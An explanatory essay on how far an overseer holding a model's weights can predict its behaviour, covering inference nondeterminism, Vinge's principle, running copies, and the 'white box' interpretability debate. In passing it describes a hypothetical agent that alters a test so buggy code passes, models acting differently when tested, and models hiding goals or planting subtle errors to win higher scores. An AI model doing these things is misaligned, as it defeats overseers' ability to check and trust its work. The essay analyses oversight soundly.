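# Running an AI model versus predicting it: what access to the weights and equal computing power reveal about its behaviour

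## Background: what a trained model is and what holding its weights allows

Someone who wants to know how an AI model will behave can predict it by reasoning about the model, or can run the model and watch. The difference matters most when the model is more capable than the person studying it. According to an argument named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one in complicated domains. This argument leaves out an advantage of the companies that train AI models, which hold the whole model as a file and can run it on any input they can write down.

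### From next-token probabilities to an agent

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input, the context, is a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. Its output is one score, or logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The model computes these scores through billions of multiplications and additions, using stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and using the model afterwards does not change them. Together with the code that runs them, the weights determine how the model responds to an input.

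A short formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context. The model then repeats the computation for the next token. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

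A model becomes an agent when other software carries out what it writes. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of a model whose output contains a tagged request for the weather in San Francisco. The surrounding software extracts the request, runs a weather function and adds the result to the context so the model can use it in its answer. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls this software the harness and reserves the word "agent" for the loop that the model drives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool. After a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again, and it can repeat this hundreds of times in a single task.

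Six are enough for a small example. A user writes that the test for leap years fails, and the agent sets to work:

| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | The file names |
| 2 | Open the failing test | The text of the test |
| 3 | Open the date module | The source code |
| 4 | Rewrite one line of the module | Confirmation of the change |
| 5 | Run all the tests | A report that they pass |
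| 6 | Tell the user that the bug is fixed | Nothing; the loop ends |

The policy is the rule that turns everything the AI system has seen so far into its next action, or into probabilities over next actions. It comprises the weights, the sampler and the part of the harness that assembles the context. Bolin explains, for example, that when a Codex conversation exceeds a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, which the model uses from then on. The environment is everything outside the policy that responds to its actions, which here means the file system, the test program and the user. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. In the example, it is the user's request followed by the table read row by row. The overseer is the person, laboratory or institute that holds or can run the model and must judge how it will behave.

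These terms fit together in one equation. Write $o_0$ for the user's request, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that follows it, and $h_t$ for everything up to the moment before action $a_t$. Given the request, the probability of the six-step trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{6} \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \times \prod_{t=1}^{5} E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $E$ gives the probabilities of the environment's replies. An overseer who has the weights, the harness and its settings can compute any factor $\pi$. The factors $E$ are not in the file.

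### What the overseer can do with the weights

Holding the weights permits at least eight things:

- The overseer can run the model on any input that fits into its context window, including a bug report that no user has ever sent.
- Copying the file yields as many identical models as there are computers to run them.
- Because the weights do not change during a run, the overseer can restore the model to the moment before step 4 by giving it the tokens it had at that moment.
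- The overseer can repeat a run, either with the same random draws as before or with fresh ones.
- History is open to editing, so the overseer can alter a file listing or one of the model's own earlier replies and watch what follows.
- While the model runs, the overseer can read its activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output.
- Computing gradients shows how a slight change to an input or a weight would raise or lower the probability of a given output, which helps in the search for inputs that produce a particular behaviour.
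- Retraining changes the weights themselves, and a brief round of it can bring out abilities that the model does not ordinarily display.

Researchers already combine several of these. *Turn Surgery*, the method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), starts from a finished conversation, changes one of the model's replies and then replays the user's later messages unchanged. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that have failed at a task. A reviewer picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The software resets the environment to its state just before that step, executes the new action and lets the agent continue on its own. It does this several times, and the reviewer's score is the fraction of replays in which the agent succeeds. The reset requires a saved copy of the environment as well as the model, which is easy to make when the environment is a folder of code but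 impossible when it includes a user.

A customer who reaches the model only through an interface keeps a few of these powers. The customer can send inputs, resend them, and partly edit the conversation history. Codex, for example, transmits the whole conversation with every request, so the sender could change an earlier message, but the model's previous reasoning is encrypted and the server controls the system message. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to inputs and outputs alone "black-box", and full access to weights, activations, gradients and retraining "white-box". It also describes an intermediate arrangement, in which an outsider may run any process on the model but cannot copy it. An interface could therefore grant nearly everything on the list, and customers lack most of it mainly because companies choose not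 to offer it.

Developers have usually given outside evaluators little access. Black-box access is typical of most third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators also get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice asks for at least 20 business days in most cases. For most leading models, therefore, only the company that made the model has all eight powers.

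Even the weaker form of access allows tests that an employer cannot run on a human employee. A candidate who takes a trial task twice remembers the first attempt, and no employer can return a worker to last Tuesday, delete one remark from the worker's memory and see how the week would have gone. Nora Belrose argues in the discussion under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that even with prompts as their only tool, overseers of AI would be better placed than overseers of people, because they can run many controlled experiments. Models can also be copied, unlike people. Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company that duplicates its best engineer a million times with skills and judgement intact. Because the copies share a policy, an overseer can examine one to learn about them all.

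### Why two runs on one input can differ

Repeating a run exactly takes some care. The obvious source of variation is the sampler, which draws tokens at random. An overseer can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero or reusing the same random numbers, but the outputs can still differ. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

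The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the first sum is rounded to $10^{20}$, but it evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting difference is usually far too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. The two runs then have different contexts, so their later output can differ more and more.

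Thinking Machines Lab showed that the ordinary computation of a language model gives the same result every time if the whole batch is the same. Many engineers had attributed differences between runs to processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is mostly not the cause. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, confirmed this on a range of models. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size were held constant. The exception was some models in compressed integer formats, where one piece of code added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya also wrote a program for an ordinary processor that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips bit for bit, including rounding errors.

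Another remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch. When He did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The method is slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind, but how well they work depends on the model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested deterministic modes against a strict standard, which requires the same prompt and sampler state, under a fixed configuration, to give bit-identical scores at every position that both runs reach. They varied the batch, the way the server splits up a long prompt and the reuse of stored results. Most of the modes passed on Llama 3.1 8B, but all of them failed in every category on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, passed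 all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and machine-checked proofs cover its scheduling, its storage and the arithmetic on the chip. It still runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

Exact agreement between different types of chip is harder. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced differing answers at temperature zero to the type and number of chips and to batch size, and found that using 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the usual 16-bit kind, removed nearly all of the variation. An overseer with the weights can therefore remove nearly all of this numerical noise, though the model will run more slowly. A customer using the model through an interface cannot control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

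A perfectly repeatable run shows only what the model does with one particular set of random draws. An overseer usually wants to know how the model will behave for future users. Their draws will be different and aren't known yet, so the overseer can learn only how probable a given behaviour is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model's behaviour is a distribution, which a single fixed output misrepresents.

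The overseer can read the distribution for the next token directly from the scores, but cannot calculate the probability of a behaviour over a whole trajectory this way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and no one can add up the probabilities of all those that contain the behaviour. In practice, the overseer runs the model repeatedly and counts how often the behaviour occurs. If the overseer restores the bug-fixing agent to the moment before step 4 a hundred times, and it repairs the date module in 93 runs but alters the test so that the faulty code passes in the other seven, the overseer can estimate that the agent cheats about 7% of the time in that situation. A single run at temperature zero could easily have shown only a clean repair.

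None of this requires the overseer to understand the model. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares sees "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Quintin Pope, who wrote the essay Soares was criticising with Belrose, replied that their argument had never depended on such understanding. He said that training with access to the weights controls a system better than training without it, even if the trainer doesn't know how the system works inside. Pope's reply is about how well people can shape a model, which is a separate matter from how well they can predict what it will do. When predicting, the overseer has complete access to the policy but knows far less about the environment, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The question is which facts about a model's future behaviour the overseer can learn from this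 access, and which remain unknown.

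## The argument that a weaker agent cannot predict a stronger one

### The story Campbell turned down

The argument began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vernor Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his sister found the plot dull except for the part about the chimpanzee used in the early experiments. He wrote the chimpanzee's story first, as "Bookworm, Run!", and John W. Campbell bought it for the magazine *Analog*. Vinge meant to write the "important" story, with a human hero, afterwards. When he tried something similar, Campbell rejected it in a letter, telling him that he could not write such a story and "Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, opens with Vinge's account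 of the letter.

An author has to decide what each character does next. To work out what a far more intelligent person would do, the author would need to be that intelligent too.

Vinge himself drew a much broader conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because they expected machines more intelligent than people to take over the course of events. He illustrated this in a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, by saying that a time traveller could explain the 21st century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but no one could explain it to a goldfish. His claim was about whether people could understand such a future at all. The argument now named after him is narrower and easier to test, because it concerns only the exact actions of a single agent.

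### The argument in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the author's problem to machines. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. The reasoning in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* comes to this:

1. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play those moves yourself.
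2. If you played those moves, you would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot predict each of Deep Blue's moves.

This conclusion is an instance of Vinge's principle that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the three premises.

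Premise 1, that you could play whatever you predict, holds in chess because anyone can move the pieces. It also holds for language models, since anyone who could predict a model's next thousand tokens could type them. It fails for physical skills, since a spectator might know exactly where a tennis champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. The argument also requires predictions for any position that might come up in your own games. Someone who had memorised Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov could predict every move in a replay, but would not know what to play once a new opponent made a different move.

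Premise 2 is that copying Deep Blue's moves would make you as strong as Deep Blue. This is plausible in chess because both players see the whole position. In poker, the best action depends on cards that only one player can see, so a spectator may fail to predict a champion because they lack information, not skill. The argument is about skill, so it applies to an AI agent only if the predictor knows what the agent has observed.

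To play as well as Deep Blue by copying it, you would also have to predict every move. Suppose you predict each move correctly with 90% probability, independently of the others. Over 40 moves, you would get all of them right in only 1.5% of games. In the rest, you would play at least one move Deep Blue would not have played, and that move might lose the game. A weak player can therefore predict many of a strong player's moves, such as the recapture of a queen, and remain weak. The argument rules out only predictions good enough to win with. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no one can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, but he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

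Premise 3, that you play worse than Deep Blue, rests on the results of games. Yampolskiy replaces it with a definition, that a superintelligence is smarter than any person, and offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. But a person could make the same decisions without being as smart, by reading them off a second copy of the system. The proof works only if the predictor has no such help, a condition Yampolskiy does not state.

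The argument also does not work in reverse, because an unpredictable agent is not necessarily more intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that an opponent who picks moves at random is also unpredictable, yet you should expect to win. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

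### Rich domains

Premise 3 is false in tic-tac-toe. An attentive adult can play perfectly, so no program can play better. The program's moves may still be hard to guess, because several moves can be equally good, but the argument gives no reason to expect that difficulty.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a player can explore it completely. Some very hard problems are not rich either, such as guessing a long random password. A wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so a more intelligent guesser has almost no advantage.

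Whether a domain is rich depends on which actions it allows. Tic-tac-toe becomes rich if a player can also bribe or distract a human opponent. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but, as Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, can be sure that it will not knock the board over. An AI agent that can run programs, browse the web and write to people has a very rich domain, and an overseer can rule out few of its possible actions in this way.

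In a rich domain, people may also fail to see what an action will achieve. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. This person could know every part the builder would install and still not know that the machine would cool the room.

### Vingean uncertainty

A weaker player facing Deep Blue can predict the result better than the moves. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a capable agent's next action but confident of the outcome it will bring about. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot guess a single turn but is confident of arriving.

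That confidence depends on knowing that the friend who is driving wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there and knows the city. Deep Blue's programmers had similar knowledge because they had designed its search for winning moves. Nobody writes a goal into a language model's weights this way, so the overseer has to infer from the model's behaviour what outcomes it tends to bring about. Vingean uncertainty is therefore much less comforting when the agent's goal is in doubt.

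Yudkowsky's chess examples show that the probabilities you assign to each move do not contain everything you believe about the game. He says he would make the same guesses about Kasparov's next move as about that of "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster, because he cannot tell their levels of play apart, yet he expects Kasparov to beat Mr. G.

Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you know nothing about chess strategy, you can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you make the same forecast for both players' next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

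A simplified position shows how this is possible. Suppose there are two moves, A and B, one of which wins and the other loses. You have no idea which is which, but Deep Blue can work it out. You therefore give each move a probability of 50%, and RandomBlue plays each half the time. For either player, the probability of winning is

$$P(\text{win}) = P(A)\,P(\text{win}\mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{win}\mid B)$$

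where $P(\text{win}\mid A)$ is the probability of a win given that the player has chosen A. Both players have $P(A) = P(B) = 0.5$. When RandomBlue chooses A, you learn nothing about whether A is good, so $P(\text{win}\mid A)$ is 0.5. When Deep Blue chooses A, you learn that A is the winning move, so $P(\text{win}\mid A)$ is 1. The same goes for B. The total is 0.5 for RandomBlue and 1 for Deep Blue. If a game contained ten such choices, and a single mistake lost it, RandomBlue would win one game in 1,024 and Deep Blue would win them all.

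If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably strong for a reason you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you did before it. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Yudkowsky's 2008 post had an earlier version of RandomBlue, which drew its moves from his own probabilities for Kasparov's moves. Some readers objected that this player would never make a dreadful move, because Yudkowsky should give zero probability to any move he was sure Kasparov would not play. That works for moves he can recognise as dreadful, but a weaker player cannot recognise them all. If he gives a total probability of 2% on each turn to moves that in fact lose, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one in 40 turns.

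Other readers doubted that predicting an outcome without the steps was special. One wrote that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader's answer seems right. You can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom from the probabilities of every bounce, but to calculate that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to, as well as the probabilities of each of his moves.

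The gap between Deep Blue and RandomBlue exists only because your computing power is limited. Whether A or B wins follows from the rules of chess, which you already know. A logically omniscient reasoner, one who knows every logical consequence of its knowledge, would know which move was better. If it also knew Deep Blue's program, it would assign the correct move a probability of 100%, and a RandomBlue built on its forecasts would play exactly like Deep Blue. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an intermediate case, a player that draws its moves from Kasparov's forecasts of his own play. The reader expected this player to be extremely strong, and to equal Kasparov if Kasparov were intelligent enough to solve chess.

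### Working out Deep Blue's moves by hand

A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's principle asked whether a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. The program is a list of instructions, each simple enough for a person to follow. At the end, the person would know Deep Blue's exact move.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who needed one minute for each position would take about 68,000 years to find a move that Deep Blue found in three minutes. But the reader was asking a question of principle. If a person can do whatever the computer does, only more slowly, it is unclear in what sense Deep Blue is "more intelligent". The reader concluded that the principle does not apply to Deep Blue "unless there are time constraints".

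The Arbital article partly allows for the objection, since it says that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". Pencil and paper are hardly a machine, but they serve the same purpose here, because they let a person carry out a computation too long to do in the head.

The objection shows that premise 3 is incomplete, because whether you play as well as Deep Blue depends on how long you have and what tools you may use. The argument holds if you have a normal chess clock and no help, but with paper and unlimited time you can match Deep Blue by playing the moves that the computation yields. Vinge's principle is then that if you cannot match an agent's choices with the time and tools you have, you cannot predict all of those choices with the same time and tools.

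Vinge's 1993 essay distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind, but the distinction does not rescue the stronger claim. He called a mind "weakly superhuman" if it was like a human mind but faster, and "strongly superhuman" if it was better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, and a person who merely thought for longer might likewise never think of what a strongly superhuman machine would do. But a person who correctly follows the instructions in the machine's program will still get its answer, even without seeing why the answer is a good one.

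An overseer with a model's weights has the same opportunity, and computers to do the arithmetic quickly. Running a copy may show what the deployed model will do before it acts, although two machines that try to predict each other face further limits.

### Approving an agent without knowing its actions

Vinge's principle also applies to an agent that designs its own successor, such as an AI system that rewrites its program to become more intelligent or builds a more capable system to take over its work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who argue that such an agent has to reason about its successor in abstract terms. If it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. They call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

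People do something similar when they make plans. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city before setting off. The driver leaves some steps unplanned and trusts a future self to work them out.

In formal work, the designer approves a general statement about the successor's actions instead of a list of them:

$$\forall a\; \big(\text{the successor does } a \;\rightarrow\; a \text{ is acceptable}\big)$$

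The symbol $\forall a$ means "for every action $a$". The designer can accept this statement without knowing which actions the successor will take, just as Deep Blue's programmers could trust its way of choosing moves before knowing what the moves would be. But the designer has to vouch for every decision the successor might make. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this is harder than approving one particular action.

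The standard theory of rational choice does not allow for trusting an agent without being able to predict it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows all the consequences of its knowledge. If such an agent also knows that its future self will act rationally, it can work out what that self will do.

Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that rely on formal proofs. Suppose such an agent wants to show that whatever its successor proves will be true. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the agent has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it can do this for every statement only if its rules are inconsistent, in which case they can prove anything. An agent that trusts its successor without any reason may put off a task forever, because each time it trusts a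 later self to do it.

Demski and Garrabrant report that the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best. Fallenstein and Soares doubt that real systems would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, although they consider proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning. A company that releases a language model has to make the same kind of general judgement about actions it cannot list. It has no proof that covers them all, but it can run the model before it decides.

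## What running a copy reveals, and what it leaves unknown

A company that runs a model before releasing it has, in one sense, predicted what the model will do. But people use "predicting a model" for at least four kinds of knowledge:

- With shortcut prediction, the overseer learns what the model will output with substantially less work than running it.
- The overseer can also learn the output on a particular input by running a copy on that input first.
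- Knowing the effects of an output goes further. Someone may have read every line of a plan and still not know what will happen when people carry it out.
- The most general kind is knowing what the model does on every input of some type, such as every request to fix a bug.

Running a copy gives the overseer the output on a particular input. By itself, it gives none of the others.

### A chess engine on a laptop

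Suppose you have a chess engine on your laptop that beats every human player, and an identical copy will play a match on another machine tomorrow. To find out what the copy will do in a certain position, you run your engine on that position. Your engine captures a pawn with a rook, although the opponent can then take the rook. If both copies have the same settings, start with an empty memory, search to the same depth and use a single processor core, tomorrow's copy will make the same move in that position.

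Getting this answer took you as much computation as the copy will use, so it was no shortcut. If you had stopped the search halfway, you would have seen the move that looked best at that point. That move is often the final choice too, but you can't tell in which positions it will change without finishing the search.

You know less about the effects of the move. The engine's score and predicted continuation are forecasts that assume the opponent will reply as the engine would. You can let two copies play out the rest of the game and see which wins, but tomorrow's opponent may not capture the rook, and then the game will go differently.

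One run also shows very little about other positions. To find out whether the engine ever gives up a rook for a pawn when it is already winning, you could try a thousand winning positions. A single sacrifice would show that it does, but if you found none, you would still not know about the positions you had not tried, and there are too many to try them all. A programmer can learn some general facts from the code without running the engine. For example, if the code lets the engine choose only from legal moves, the engine will never move a bishop like a knight.

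You can know the effects of a move without knowing the move, or vice versa. Before you ran the engine, you were confident that it would win but did not know how. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Now you know the move, but you still believe it is good only because of the engine's record, since you cannot see why it is worth giving up a rook.

### The person and the engine as one player

The argument about Deep Blue reached a contradiction because it assumed that you play worse than Deep Blue. With a chess engine on a laptop, you can play as well as the engine by entering your opponent's moves and copying the replies. Tournament organisers ban this because it lets players win games they would lose alone. If you and the laptop count as one player, that player is not weaker than the engine, so the contradiction disappears. The original assumption is still true of you without the laptop.

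An overseer who runs a copy of the model can be said to predict its output, even though a computer does the calculation. Astronomers also use computers to predict eclipses, and nobody credits those predictions to the computer alone. The overseer needs to know the output in time to act on it, and it doesn't matter whether they worked it out by understanding the model or read it from the copy's output.

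However, the combined player plays exactly as well as the engine, so you can't correct the engine's mistakes and will copy its blunders. This matters little in chess, because the rules determine who has won and anyone can see the result. But an overseer who must approve an AI agent's plan often has no comparable result to check until the agent has acted.

### Outputs that people can read but cannot judge

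Suppose a hospital asks an AI model to redesign the way it orders and stores medicines, and the model writes a 200-page plan. The overseer runs a copy on the same request, with the same random draws and numerical settings, and gets the whole plan a day before the hospital does. Even with the exact text, the overseer may still be unable to tell whether the plan will leave the hospital short of insulin in February.

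Running the copy removes one source of surprise, because it shows the overseer the plan even if no one could have imagined it. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot effectively imagine or search through all its options. Yudkowsky points out that even a program less competent than people can surprise them if it searches among possibilities they find hard to explore.

A second source of surprise remains, which Arbital's *Strong uncontainability* defines. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that people do not know, so that they would not expect its strategy to work even if they knew exactly what it was. In the air conditioner example, the medieval reader of the blueprint did not know facts such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

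In Yudkowsky's version of the example, nobody runs the air conditioner for the medieval reader or explains how it works, though either would help. Running the model that designed the air conditioner produces only the blueprint. To find out what the machine does, someone has to build it and switch it on. When the output is a small computer program, the overseer can run it on an isolated test machine. But testing the new ordering system means using it in a hospital, or in an imitation of one that may get important details wrong.

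An explanation is easier to get, because the overseer can question the copy at length and check the facts it gives against other sources. But the copy has the same policy as the model that wrote the plan, so if the plan is misleading, the explanation may be misleading in the same way. In a 2023 comment on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks raised a related worry that if people train AI systems to produce outputs that look good to human evaluators, the systems will learn to introduce subtle errors that earn them higher scores than they deserve. The better a system learned to do this, the less an overseer would gain from reading its plans in advance.

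How much a reader can judge depends heavily on the subject. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as an example where people know the rules well enough to set limits on any agent, however intelligent. An overseer can reject a plan to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents without understanding the rest of it. Human psychology is the opposite case, since it is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the tricks people have already discovered were often surprising. An overseer may understand every word of a short, plainly worded email to a company's accountant and still not know whether the accountant will transfer the money.

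Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligent machine could have abilities that no one could explain even to people who had seen them in use. Its one trivial exception is that people could simulate another mind's understanding by following rules and storing the intermediate results outside their heads, as a person could work out Deep Blue's move on paper.

In a 2023 statement quoted in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warned that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike, an alignment researcher, argues in a later newsletter essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that people do not have to solve that problem directly. He says they need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They will be able to understand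 its work, he argues, because alignment research is their own field.

That is a good reason to expect that people can follow the work of a model about as capable as they are. But a new method for training superintelligent systems is a plan with effects, and researchers might understand every step of it and still not know whether it would succeed on a system more capable than any they had tested. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike described the work so far as "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. This easy period may end at different times in different fields, when the model's work in each goes beyond what its readers can check.

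### Whether AI models are white boxes

An overseer who cannot judge a plan by reading it might try to learn more by looking inside the model that wrote it. In 2023, several researchers argued about how useful this access was. In a September essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) called brains black boxes and artificial neural networks white boxes, because developers have "full read-write access" to everything inside a network. Electrodes can measure only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, so parents and teachers have to influence a child from outside.

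Belrose argued that the main benefit is a better way of training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to improve the model's performance, then changes it slightly. Belrose argued that this would almost surely make a model less likely to have a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does not help it get good feedback and gradient descent favours simple solutions. Nobody can confirm this general claim about what training tends to produce by running a model on one input.

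Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated this argument in a joint essay, "AI is easy to control". In a reply, Marks did not see strong evidence against a model hiding its goals until after training, lacking enough confidence in researchers' understanding of these tendencies or in the way the two argued from it. Belrose and Pope also pointed out, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that researchers can run a model in many simulated environments and reset its memories each time. The experiments can then be repeated exactly, without the model adapting to the researchers, which is impossible in psychology. For example, a researcher can change one sentence of the hospital's request, hold everything else fixed and see whether the plan changes. This is the method used with the chess engine, repeated thousands of times. It can show which changes to the input alter the output, but not how the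 model arrives at either version.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied on 1 December 2023 that people should stop using the terms "white box" and "black box", because different fields use them differently. He proposed two facts that both sides could accept. The first is that developers can view all of a model's weights and activations and apply gradient descent to it, which no one can do even to a mouse. The second is that if a model reliably answers a prompt with "apple", he might need decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not say "banana". The designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left when air pressure is unusually low, however, could probably explain why fairly quickly. Byrnes did not think that either fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

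Anyone with the weights can run the model on that one prompt and see "apple", so they don't need the explanation to predict its answer. The explanation becomes useful for prompts that no one has run. Similarly, designers who know why their aeroplane pitches left can work out what it will do at pressures that no pilot has yet met. An overseer who has only a list of prompts and answers has a much weaker basis for predicting the answer to a new prompt. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought decades might be too pessimistic, and guessed from the results so far that researchers could have a fairly rigorous way of answering such questions in less than a decade.

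Soares made a similar point about speed in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought it was undermined by slow progress in interpretability research, which tries to work out how models compute their answers. He also expected this research to help people build more capable models before it helped them make models safe. He doubted that the first theory of how AI systems think would still hold for much more capable systems, noting that Newton's mechanics had passed a great many tests and still failed at high energies.

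Byrnes had a separate objection to the argument from experiments. He expected future AI to work more like a brain, whose connections change as it learns. Even reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights, so earlier experiments would have been on a slightly different system. He also doubted that controlling what a system sees and hears gives much control over it, since a person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed staring into space.

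Belrose replied in the comments that researchers could run experiments in which the system learned in different environments. They could also interrupt its reasoning at any point, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. Belrose denied that the argument depended on future AI resembling a language model.

Belrose is right that an overseer can still run a copy of a system after it learns, by saving the changed weights. But the system's behaviour now depends on everything it has learned as well as on its latest input, so there are far more cases to test, and Byrnes has good reason to doubt that old experiments cover them. Belrose and Byrnes are partly answering different questions, since Belrose describes how to find out what a system does after a particular history, while Byrnes asks what anyone can know about all the histories it might have.

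### Access and understanding since 2025

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went much further than Pope and Belrose, telling the US president and later the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding how models reach their conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares recount this in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers at leading AI companies rejected the claim, and a partner at the firm later acknowledged it was untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be.

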